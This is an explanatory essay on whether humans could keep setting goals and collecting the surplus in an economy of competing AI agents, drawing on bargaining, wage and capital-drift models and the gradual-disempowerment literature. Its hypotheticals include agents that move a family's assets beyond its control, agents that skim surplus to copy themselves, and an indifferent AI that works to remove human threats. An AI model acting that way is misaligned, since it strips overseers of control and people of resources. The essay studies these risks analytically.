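# Could humans keep setting the goals and collecting the surplus in an economy run by competing AI agents?

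## What the arrangement is, and what it would mean for it to last

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can acquire and spend resources while doing so. In a power-sharing arrangement, such agents would do nearly all the work in an economy and compete with one another for customers, energy and computing power. People would still hold the top position by choosing the economy's high-level goals and receiving its surplus, which is the output left after the machines' running costs and upkeep. Whether such an arrangement could last is an open question in AI governance, and work on it draws on bargaining theory, evolutionary biology, the study of political institutions and computer science.

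AI agents in late 2026 fit only part of this description. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems already act as if they pursue goals, including some their developers did not intend. According to Mohseni, AI would stop depending on people once it could do all the work humans do and robots could run the entire supply chain for computing, so that machines build and maintain other machines. Neither has happened yet, so any account of a fully automated economy is partly a forecast.

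### A household and its agent

A hypothetical household owns a small stake in a data centre and has one AI agent acting for it. The parents have given the agent short instructions: keep the family secure, stay out of weapons companies, and pay them whatever is left at the end of each month. The agent rents out the family's share of the computing power, hires other agents for tasks it does badly, moves savings between investments, disputes bills with the insurer and blocks fraud attempts by other people's agents. It brings in 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go on electricity, replacement chips and fees. The family gets the other 40 and spends them on a garden, a cello and a grandmother's care. Nobody in the household has a job or could find one at a wage worth having.

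The family could lose goal control, which is the ability to set and later change what AI systems work toward. It could also lose the surplus, and either loss can happen without the other.

Suppose the agent moves the family's assets into a very large fund run by other AI agents, because large funds earn more. The family keeps receiving its 40 units, and after a few years it receives 50. Then the mother learns that the fund owns a company that is draining a nearby river. She wants to sell, but none of her instructions change what the fund does. The family still collects the surplus but has lost goal control over the assets that produce it.

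In the opposite case, the agent obeys every instruction and sells the river company the same afternoon. But its rivals have bought faster hardware and better lawyers, so it has to spend 98 of its 100 units to keep up. The family has full goal control but only 2 units left to use as it likes.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a future that resembles the allowance in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly wants neighbours who respect property. Hanson expected people's "retirement income" to buy "a comfortable if not central place", from which they could watch what the robots made of the world. These retirees would decide how to spend their own money but have little control over anything else.

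Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, count a similar future as a loss. They call it relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through shares or state payments, while AI systems command a growing part of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

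We could not tell from growth figures which of these futures had come about. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes relative disempowerment as a time of apparent prosperity, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns similarly of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while humans gradually lose control. In that paper's bad case, agents divert capital and computing power toward proxy measures unrelated to what people want, and they extract more resources than they return.

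People can also disagree about what counts as losing the surplus. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguished two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the losers' resources pass to the winners until the losers die out. In the second, the losers survive, perhaps in the same numbers, but hold an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. For example, if the economy grows a hundredfold while a family's income doubles, the family is richer than before, but its share of total income falls to one-fiftieth of what it was. Bostrom regarded even the second outcome as a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have gone to something better.

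Mohseni uses a more modest test: whether people are better off than they were before AI. The paper models human wellbeing as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of all resources that people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, which gives about 0.63. AI raises s, so people need only a share of 1/s to get back to 0.63. If AI makes resources a hundred times as productive, people could give up 99 percent of them and be as well off as before. Mohseni does not defend this baseline as the right moral standard, and notes that using a standard of fair division would change the verdict on some outcomes. The formula also measures only resources, so a family living on an allowance could pass the test without any control over goals.

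### Who does the work and who directs it

In his 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", Joe Carlsmith argues that people who cannot compete as workers need not drop out of the economy altogether, because labour is distinct from the values that direct it and from the things valued. He does expect that, near the limits of technology, human labour will be uncompetitive in almost every job, and he doubts that a taste for human priests or poets will change this much.

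His example is a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard does the work, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The guard's work serves the parent's purpose even if the parent would be useless against a burglar and sleeps through the whole shift. These roles are easy to confuse because in most jobs today one person fills them all. A baker, for instance, bakes largely to look after herself. In a power-sharing arrangement, the roles are split between AI agents, which do the work, and humans, whose values direct it and whose lives are among the things it is for.

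The example shows that weak workers can be effective principals, but it relies on the parent being able to replace the guard, the police coming if the guard robs the house, and the guard being about as clever as the parent. A household with a far more capable AI agent needs a substitute for each of these conditions, or an agent that would not rob the house even without them. The second option depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system values what the people it serves value.

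Carlsmith does not think the separation settles the matter. Even a perfectly loyal agent may be at a disadvantage because of what its employer values. It has to protect fragile human bodies, and it may refuse to lie or steal when a rival would do both.

Bostrom's essay describes an extreme case of the separation going wrong. He imagined uploads, which are human minds running as software, that buy more and more of their thinking from specialist modules, first arithmetic, then language, and finally "executive-modules" that read a mind's goals and manage its assets. Uploads that keep doing these things for themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose to their competitors. The process could end in a wealthy and intricate society where work continues but no conscious being is left to benefit from it.

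### Existing and lasting

An arrangement is in equilibrium under given circumstances when no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. To be stable, it must also persist as AI grows more capable and withstand small departures from it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose now that the household's agent cares nothing for the family, but the family still does useful work, such as repairing the data centre and signing documents that only a human may sign. Without that help, the agent's output would fall from 100 to 50. Paying the family 40 leaves the agent with 60, before running costs, so the agent pays, the family cooperates, and neither gains by stopping. Over the following decade, robots learn to do the repairs and machine signatures become legally valid. The agent could now produce 95 without the family, while paying would still leave it with 60, so it stops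 paying. The bargain was an equilibrium when it began, and it ended even though the family did nothing differently.

By Mohseni's definition, a relationship between people and AI persists along a path of rising capability only if, at every point on the path, both are better off than they would be without the other. Benefiting both at the start and the end is not enough. This standard seems right, because people who lose their position partway may be unable to regain it.

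An equilibrium can also be bad for people. Bargaining theory guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed. Economists and biologists often use a different baseline, which is what each side would have had if the two had never met. For people, that is the world before AI. If bargaining with powerful AI systems failed, people would not simply return to that world. They might lose land, energy and materials to the machines, through conflict or ordinary competition. As Mohseni points out, both sides can therefore accept a peaceful and efficient agreement that leaves the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

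Small departures are a separate danger. A million loyal agents might each hand over 40 units while one hands over 39 and spends the extra unit on copying itself. If nobody notices, there will be more agents like it next year, and the surplus will shrink without any rebellion. Mohseni borrows a test for this from evolutionary biology, in which a population of aligned AI systems is evolutionarily stable if less aligned variants cannot spread through it when they are rare.

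An arrangement can also change the conditions that keep it in place. Greif and Laitin (2004) developed this idea for human institutions in *A theory of endogenous institutional change*. They call an institution self-enforcing when the people in it find it best to go along with it, which holds under some range of conditions. The institution is self-reinforcing if its own effects gradually widen that range, and self-undermining if they narrow it. A family that leaves everything to its agent for twenty years could forget how to check the accounts, and the arrangement would then survive fewer shocks than it did at the start. If the family spends part of its surplus on independent auditors, the arrangement might instead come to survive more.

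Bostrom argued that a single country or bloc could shape the competition within its borders so that worthwhile but unproductive ways of life survived. But rival powers that cared only about output would then outgrow it, and selection would resume between powers. He concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. He said this might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a self-enforcing shared moral code. Much of the later debate is about whether a looser arrangement would be enough.

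### Where the question came from

Bostrom returned to competing machine minds in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, he forecast that in a world of cheap machine workers, light regulation and well-protected property, wages would fall to about the price of the machine substitute, capital would earn all the income, and its owners would become very rich. In that forecast the whole arrangement depends on property, as it did for Hanson in 2009, when he argued that shared law matters more than shared values.

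In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) moved the discussion from income to influence by asking when people could match whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain power over the long-run future. Kulveit and colleagues then described gradual disempowerment, the best-known recent version of the worry, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a takeover. They argued that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

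David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who all co-wrote that paper, also organised the first workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", according to the attendee notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. The workshop took place on 14 July 2025, and its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included the question "which positive equilibria are stable, if any".

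Two of the talks addressed a version of that question. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist who had studied the problem with Allan Dafoe, argued that rivalry between states can push governments into mistreating the people they rule. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which an equilibrium that maintains citizens' welfare exists if there are only two states. The two claims are compatible, since the outcome may depend on how many states are competing. Patell also showed only that such an equilibrium exists, and it could still disappear as AI improved or a third state entered.

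Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that "still no one has proposed, in my mind, any especially plausible trajectory" in which AGI arrives and human interests are respected. He thought the best plan on offer was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is one organiser's judgement, and he added that doom was not obvious either. He had also wanted the speakers to state more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones, so the lack of a plausible trajectory may partly reflect how little anyone had tried to describe one. He hopes to build a new research field out of the disciplines involved, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

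The organisers scheduled a second workshop, on culture, economics and governance, for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, and a third for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. The speakers for the third included Christiano, on "A typical, reasonably-good future". The third workshop's announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still listed as an open question whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values".

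## Where human income would come from once machines do the work

Most families today live on wages, and many also receive pensions, benefits or schooling that other people's taxes pay for. Once machines do the work, the surplus could still reach people through pay, ownership (as with a family that lives on income from its stake in a data centre) or transfers. Pay looks like the weakest of these. Ownership is more secure, but people can gradually lose their share without anyone breaking a rule. Transfers need someone willing and able to collect the money for them. How people spend their income also matters, because money spent on AI services may never return to them.

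### Pay when machines can do every job

Wages would probably not fall to zero. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) concludes that once computers can do any job given enough processing power, a worker is worth the processing she saves. Suppose a data centre would need 1,000 hours to do a year of a bookkeeper's work, and an hour of processing rents for $20. No employer would pay her more than $20,000 a year, because it could rent the processing instead. But an employer that offered much less would lose her to a rival, which could hire her and rent out the machines she freed. Her pay would therefore settle near $20,000, however rich the owners of the machines became.

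Restrepo writes the wage of a worker with skill s as A × CEU(s). CEU(s), or compute-equivalent units, is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker at the most demanding task she can do, and A is the output that one more unit of computing yields. In his basic model, A settles at a constant, so wages level off while output grows as fast as the supply of computing.

People may keep some jobs. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but only where they do it so cheaply that the computing power needed to replace them is better used elsewhere.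 Workers in these jobs earn even less than it would cost to replace them.

Labour's share of income then shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which puts all of humanity at no more than about 10^28. He puts the world's computers at about 10^21, so people are still far ahead on this measure. If machines reached the long-run estimate he cites, 10^54, labour would earn less than one part in 10^25 of total income.

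Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages might change during that transition. They rank all tasks by how hard they are for a machine, and let machines take over every task below a frontier that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so cheap machine output in one makes human work in another more valuable, and early automation raises pay. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Eventually there are more workers than the remaining tasks can use, and the extra workers have to compete directly with machines. Since all workers are alike in the basic model, that competition sets everybody's wage. Pay falls to what a machine earns when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the stock of capital and L the supply of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of work.

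In one example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent, so the fall is complete while nearly a tenth of tasks still require people.

Investment can delay the fall in wages, because more machines make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the build-up of capital. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too hard for existing machines. But if human brains can do only a finite number of tasks and machines learn to do them all, wages collapse however much society saves. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening over 20 years and over five. Wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case.

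Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group are better off. Some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If pay outside the zone were less than the value of what they could produce inside it, moving people in would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. So total pay outside must be at least as high as it was before AI.

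The proof works, but the earlier economy it uses for comparison has no computing at all. Korinek and Suh's model likewise sets pay under full automation equal to pay in an economy where machines do nothing, which in their example is far below the peak. Workers' pay today is either still rising toward that peak or near it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this point in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, and call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They add that the shareholders of AI firms might become powerful enough to keep workers from earning even what they contribute.

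The zone without AI also needs fields, metals and electricity, and it would have to match what the machine economy can pay for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such inputs are scarce, but replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, and that people own the land. Landowners would benefit more than their tenants.

A society could also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines can do everything. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about athletes, since nobody would watch a machine to admire human effort. Carlsmith's doubt about how many people such tastes could employ applies here too. And if a machine could replace a judge, the judge's pay is partly a transfer from whoever funds the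 court.

### Comparative advantage and the price of energy

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism about wages in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least value elsewhere, even if another producer is better at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can provide $200 worth of care. Using the computing power for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the doctor keeps her job even though the machine is five times as productive at medicine.

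Smith's numbers fit Restrepo's formula. The doctor does a fifth as much work as the machine, so replacing her would take a fifth of its computing power, which would be worth $400 if used for engineering. She keeps her job because her hour is worth only $200. The $400 is a ceiling on her pay, and it is that high only because computing power is so valuable in engineering.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the ceiling on wages rises. Smith expects it to, because a richer society spends more and so bids up the price of the most valuable uses of AI. In Restrepo's basic model the ceiling stays fixed. But when he adds AI systems that do scientific research, each unit of computing becomes more productive as technology advances. His formula for output then implies that wages also rise, but more slowly than output, so wages can grow while labour's share of income vanishes. Korinek and Suh also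 find that automating innovation raises the returns to everything, including labour.

Restrepo also explains why people and machines would not permanently divide the work between them. If machines did only engineering and people only medicine, the amount of engineering would grow with the supply of chips while the number of medical appointments stayed the same. Where growth needs both, it eventually becomes worthwhile to move some machines into medicine.

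Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Computing power qualifies because a human doctor uses none, but energy does not because people need it too. Smith accepts that if AI companies could turn more energy into more computing without hitting another obstacle, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food. He compares this to the fate of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived but needed city land and human care that had become more valuable in other uses.

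Suppose a piano teacher earns 30 units a year and spends 10 on the land, food and heating that keep her alive. If a data centre can earn 50 from the same land and energy, its owner will outbid her. She may still have a comparative advantage in teaching the piano, but she cannot live on what it earns. A commenter under *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if the resources that sustain a person could produce more AI labour, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory". *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or how the gains are divided. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objects that the textbook model rests on simplifications that fail in a world so different from the one it was developed in.

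Smith's first defence is that chips are hard to build for reasons that have little to do with energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little. His second is that governments would step in before people starved. But he mentions cases where markets sent local resources to distant buyers and left residents short, including farm businesses on the Colorado River and cash crops during a famine in nineteenth-century India. Two years later, he reposted the essay as an argument for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

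The cost of building chip factories seems likely to protect wages for the next several years, but less so after that. Once machines do nearly all the work, that cost will consist mostly of energy, materials, land and machine time. People need the first three, and machine time competes with their labour. Protecting wages would then depend on the law limiting what data centres may use.

### How ownership can drift away

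If pay shrinks, income from property might replace it. In a 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, Rob Wiblin asked why anyone should worry about income if people own all the AI systems, since the profits would flow back to them. That is right as long as people own everything. Smith himself worries that AI might come to own its means of production, and a simple calculation shows that AI-run property could grow large even from a small start.

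Call an organisation AI-run if its profits stay under the control of AI agents and no person can withdraw them. It might be a fund whose shares belong to other such funds, or a company whose managers never pay a dividend and whose shareholders cannot make them. Suppose all capital earns a yearly return r. People reinvest a fraction s of their returns and live on the rest, so human capital grows by a factor of 1 + sr a year. AI-run organisations have nobody to feed and reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 1 + r. Every year, therefore, the ratio of human to AI-run capital changes by the factor

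(1 + sr) / (1 + r).

If people and AI-run organisations earn the same return on capital but only people consume part of it, the ratio of human to AI capital shrinks every year. Suppose people start with 90 units and AI-run organisations with 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the return is 20 percent, and people reinvest three quarters of it while the organisations reinvest all of it, the ratio is multiplied each year by 1.15/1.20, or about 0.958. It falls to 1 after ln 9 / ln(1.20/1.15) years, which is about 52.

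| Yearly return | Years until AI-run capital equals human capital | Growth of human capital by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 183 | about 860-fold |
| 20% | about 52 | about 1,360-fold |
| 100% | about 16 | about 10,000-fold |

Nobody in this calculation becomes poorer. In the 20 percent case, people live on 4.5 units in the first year, and their consumption then grows by 15 percent a year. But their share shrinks, and with it their influence in markets where the two sides bid for the same things. After another 52 years the ratio would be 1 to 9.

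If people reinvested 99 percent of their returns instead of 75, the two sides would take much longer to become equal, about 1,300 years. A population whose wealth had grown a thousandfold could easily live on 1 percent of its returns, although families with little property would have to spend most of theirs. Returns also probably wouldn't stay steady. In the 20 percent case, total capital grows about 2,450-fold before the two sides are equal, and land or energy would probably become scarce long before that. Returns would then fall and the drift would slow, but people would be bidding against machines for the scarce resource.

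A tax can stop the drift. If a government takes 25 percent of the returns that AI-run organisations retain, and people consume the proceeds, AI-run capital also grows by 15 percent a year and the ratio stays at 9 to 1. The tax rate has to equal the fraction of returns that people consume, or exceed it if their own investments do worse. For example, a family that avoids weapons companies might earn 18 percent while AI-run funds earn 20. Its capital would grow by 13.5 percent a year, and the tax needed to match that is 32.5 percent. If people invested the tax proceeds instead of spending them, their share would rise. This remedy works only if the state keeps taxing AI on its citizens' behalf.

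### Old fortunes and new kinds of capital

Human owners might lose ground even if they saved as much of their income as the machines did. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed families held much of Europe's capital and most of its political power, so they were well placed to fund factories and railways. Within two centuries they had become a minor force. In answer to Wiblin, Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, whose members knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was going on but somehow still missed most of the new wealth.

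Landowners may have missed out on much of the new wealth because they did not understand the businesses creating it, and because many of those firms grew from a small loan by reinvesting their profits and needed little outside money. A landlord also knew what a field would yield and could charge nearly all of it in rent. He did not know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill's owner kept what it earned above the rent. Investors in an economy of AI agents might know as little about what almost any of their firms could earn. Even small losses would compound, because the agents would invest what they kept for themselves. If the agents took 1 percent of the human owners' share in each round of investment, that share would halve after 69 rounds. If they took half each time, it would fall to about 6 percent of its original size after four.

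A modern investor can buy a slice of the whole stock market, which an eighteenth-century duke could not. This helps only partly, because index funds hold companies that are already large and listed, while much of the growth in a technological upheaval happens in young private firms. A stronger objection to the comparison with the aristocracy is that the mill owners were people. If AI agents found the new firms on behalf of human clients, old owners lose to new owners, but humanity's total share need not fall. People in general would therefore lose as the aristocracy did only if AI systems can accumulate wealth for themselves, which depends on their property rights.

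The landowners' decline was also mild. Their descendants have modern medicine and often a house in the country, and many live more comfortably than their ancestors, although Duvenaud believes the class ended up slightly poorer. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small rent forever, and he expects a long period of luxury apartments and cheap services. He sees the danger coming later, once the machine economy has doubled enough times to make land or power scarce again. A family on an acre might then look "criminally decadent" to a society that could use the same land to run millions of digital minds.

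Others worry that wealth would never change hands again. Today, rich people have trouble buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, but SpaceX still won. Once rich people can rent the best AI engineers, a gifted outsider has no way to beat someone with an established fortune, and those who own capital when the change comes keep their lead. Scott Alexander (2025) explains in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed while the total grows enormously.

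The drift formula can produce both predictions. If everyone earns and reinvests at the same rate, the factor is one and shares stay constant, but if some owners earn or reinvest more than others, their shares grow. The outcome depends on differences in behaviour and law that nobody can yet observe.

Alexander doubts that the frozen order would last. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may be less tolerant of immortal, unemployed ones. He thinks it "pretty likely" that fortunes would eventually even out through taxes that kept the return on capital below the economy's growth rate. Large families would split some estates. Space also offers plenty of room, since the galaxy has 400 billion stars and there are about 3,000 billionaires today. He also imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year at a time when investments multiply a thousandfold annually. Someone who saved half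 of it would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything would still have only the yearly payment. In the long run, the main divide might be between people alive at the start, who would have centuries of compound returns, and those born later.

These replies are about inequality among people. They do little about AI-run organisations that save everything they earn, and the strongest reply, the tax, again needs a government that answers to voters.

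### What a basic income would cost

A family with no property and no wage would depend on transfers. Restrepo suggests that a government could either tax the owners of computing and pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land or minerals, and distribute the returns. The second option gives people a claim on the asset itself, so their income rises automatically as computing earns more.

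A third possibility is to commit a company to sharing its profits before it becomes rich. OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake, and everything beyond that was to go to a nonprofit. Alexander guesses that the plan was to distribute the excess as a basic income, and considers this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. The commitment came under pressure well before there was any excess to distribute. At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to become a for-profit company with a nonprofit attached, and one of its investors welcomed the prospect of uncapped returns.

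Attendees of the second post-AGI workshop, in December 2025, were struck by how expensive a proper basic income for the whole world would be. Paying Alexander's $50,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world economy now produces. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would be about 3 percent of output. Optimists therefore reply that even a small share of the AI companies' value would be enough, particularly if AI makes most services far cheaper.

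Both sides can be right, because the payment is unaffordable now but might be trivial later. Making it affordable would take enormous growth, enormous taxes or some of each, at a time when many people had already lost their wages. A world payment is also harder to arrange than a national one, because the states that collect the AI profits would have to send much of the money abroad.

Prices do not all fall together, which also weakens the argument that everything will become cheap. If machines make clothes, medical advice and films nearly free while the price of land rises twentyfold, a payment that covers a thousand times as many films may cover less housing than before. The cost of a basic income therefore depends on the relative price of what both people and machines need, and a payment fixed in money could lose its value just when they begin to compete for those things.

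Duvenaud also thinks transfers would strain relations between people. One person's success does not usually leave others worse off when people earn their own living, but if everyone lives on a fixed fund, more for one person means less for someone else. He compares people in that position to baby birds cheeping for food. Groups would have a motive to argue that other people's ways of life deserved less support. He concedes that the fund need not be fixed, since people could also campaign together for a larger one. A payment that the law made equal for everyone would remove much of the quarrel over shares, but people could still quarrel over who qualifies.

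### If people bought only from one another

If people spend their income on AI services and the AI agents spend nothing on people, the money moves to the machines and stays there. Two papers from 2026 study this circulation, and in both, people do best when they don't buy the better product.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed quantity of money that passes among traders. Each trader, human or AI, divides its spending in fixed proportions among the other traders and itself, where spending on itself means making a good rather than buying it. Traders care about their average benefit in the very long run, which depends on what a unit of money buys and how much money they typically hold.

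Two traders buy from each other in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much from the other's product as from its own. To see why, suppose the other trader spends all its money on what you make. If you make your own goods, all the money eventually ends up with you. If you buy from the other trader, the money passes back and forth and you hold half of it on average, so each unit of money has to buy twice as much to leave you no worse off.

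The paper's next model has two powerful AI agents and two people, and every buyer in it gets more from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents never buy from people, because they can always do better by themselves. Money that people spend on AI therefore never comes back to them, and a person who keeps spending it that way eventually has none. So in every equilibrium the two groups do not trade, and people get nothing from the AI agents even though the agents are far more capable.

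*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the future counts for less than the present. Whoever holds the single unit of wealth can spend it once per round. The first person, H1, gets a benefit of 100 from buying from the AI agent and only 5 from buying from the second person, H2. H2 gets 80 from buying from the AI agent and 100 from buying from H1. The AI agent gets 30 from buying from either person and 1,000 from doing the work itself, and it keeps the unit if it does the work itself.

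The AI agent will clearly never buy from a person. H2 prefers H1's product anyway. H1 has the difficult choice. Buying from the AI agent brings 100 once and then nothing, because the unit never returns. Buying from H2 brings only 5, but H2 sends the unit back, and H1 can spend it again two rounds later. If γ is the weight that H1 puts on the next round relative to the current one, the second plan is worth

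5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − γ²).

When γ is 0.99, this is about 251, so H1 stays loyal to H2. Each person then buys only from the other, and the arrangement is an equilibrium.

Whether H1 stays loyal to the plan depends heavily on H1's patience. The loyal plan is worth more than 100 only if H1's discount factor, γ, is above roughly 0.975. If a round lasts a year, this means H1 must discount next year's benefits by less than about 2.6 percent. At a γ of 0.95, the loyal plan is worth only about 51, so H1 does better by taking the 100. H2 then loses the money that would otherwise have kept coming every other round.

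The temptation to buy from AI agents would be stronger in an economy of millions of people. Each buyer would get the full benefit of an AI doctor or lawyer, while the loss of circulating money would fall mostly on strangers. If 2 percent of human spending went to AI agents in each round, the money left among people would halve in about 34 rounds. Keeping that money among people would take a tariff, a separate currency or a very strong custom of buying from people.

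Production in the models also requires no land or energy, so the AI agents can hurt the two people only by keeping their money. In a real economy, the human traders would have to compete with machines to buy or keep these inputs, and their closed circle would fail for the same reason as Restrepo's zone without AI. The models also hold the money supply fixed. Cai and colleagues leave a growing money supply to later work, but a central bank that created money and gave it to people would in effect be making a transfer.

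Even where the human circle holds, people do not collect the surplus. H1 settles for a benefit of 5 when 100 is on offer, and the AI agent keeps all of its own output. The circle lets people live beside a machine economy that they neither own nor tax.

Suppose instead that H1 buys from the AI agent, and a dividend from ownership or a tax returns part of the money to H1 two rounds later. With γ at 0.99, buying from the AI agent becomes H1's better plan once about 61 percent of the money returns each time. If all of it returned, H1 would get 100 every other round instead of 5. People could then use the better product without running out of money, if somebody could make the AI agents pay.

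## What people can withhold or threaten when they bargain with AI

To make AI agents pay, people need leverage, which consists of what they can withhold from AI systems and the losses they can impose on them. A family that repairs its agent's data centre can stop repairing it, and a government that runs the power grid can cut the power. Mohseni's paper models how much people could get this way. If the AI does not care about people, the result is fairly discouraging, though part of it rests on assumptions about the future that nobody can check yet.

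*A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" as Thomas Schelling did in *The Strategy of Conflict*, to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, automated trading and diplomacy. If people and machines want the same electricity, and what each side gets depends on how well it would do without the other, they are bargaining even if they only submit bids in a market and never negotiate directly.

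### How the model works

The model has one unit of resources, which stands for all land, energy, chips and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is again 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. They need a share above 1/s to beat the 0.63 they had before AI. The examples below use s = 10, so the break-even share is 0.1.

The AI has a goal of its own, such as making paperclips. Its capability is how much output toward that goal it gets from one unit of resources at full productivity, and its independence is the fraction of its full output it could produce without human contributions. People contribute only if they receive a minimum share, enough to sustain workers and the institutions and infrastructure they run. For example, the minimum share might be 0.05, and the AI might have a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.5.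 If it leaves people a share of 0.2, it makes 80 units of output. If it takes everything, people stop contributing and it makes 50.

Alignment is a weight between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is

(1 − alignment) × goal output + alignment × human payoff,

so an AI with an alignment of zero gives people something only when it gets something back.

People's disagreement point is some fraction of their 0.63, and the AI's is what it could make alone, minus any damage people can do to it. Mohseni assumes the two sides settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains over these disagreement points, a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The split also tilts toward the AI according to its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1 that covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments.

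### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI with an alignment of zero and an independence of 0.5 can make half its full output alone, so it would never leave people more than half of the resources. In general, an AI with zero alignment will give up at most a share of 1 − independence. With s = 10, people need a share above 0.1 to be better off, so exchange can work only while independence is below 0.9. At an independence of 0.95, the AI would give up at most 0.05, leaving people with a payoff of about 0.39.

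This limit does not depend on how capable the AI is. Doubling its capability doubles what it makes both with and without people's help, so the share it is willing to pay them stays the same. An extremely capable AI that still needed human technicians in its power stations would have to keep paying them, while a much less capable one that ran its own supply chain would not. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power AI needs still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

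Threats can make up part of the difference. An acceptable split that leaves people better off than before AI exists only if

break-even share < (1 − independence) + cost people can impose,

where the cost is a fraction of the AI's full output. Suppose independence is 0.95 and people could destroy 80 units of output by cutting the power. If the AI's capability is 1,000, the threat is worth 0.08, and people's total leverage of 0.13 is more than the 0.1 they need. If its capability is 10,000, the same threat is worth 0.008 and the total is only 0.058. A threat has to grow as fast as the AI does or it stops mattering. An AI that paid only because of a threat would also be better off if people did not exist, so it would have a reason to work on removing the threat.

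People must also be willing to carry out the threat. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that wants people's zinc and can either buy or steal it. The threat of punishment deters theft only if punishing the AI leaves people better off than accepting the loss. If a city's hospitals depend on a data centre, the city might not switch it off to punish the theft of a warehouse's worth of zinc. People can therefore credibly threaten less damage than they could physically do.

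Mohseni proves the inequality within the model but only assumes that AI will eventually cross it. Mohseni allows that new tasks for people could keep appearing, in which case AI might never stop depending on them.

### Needed and still worse off

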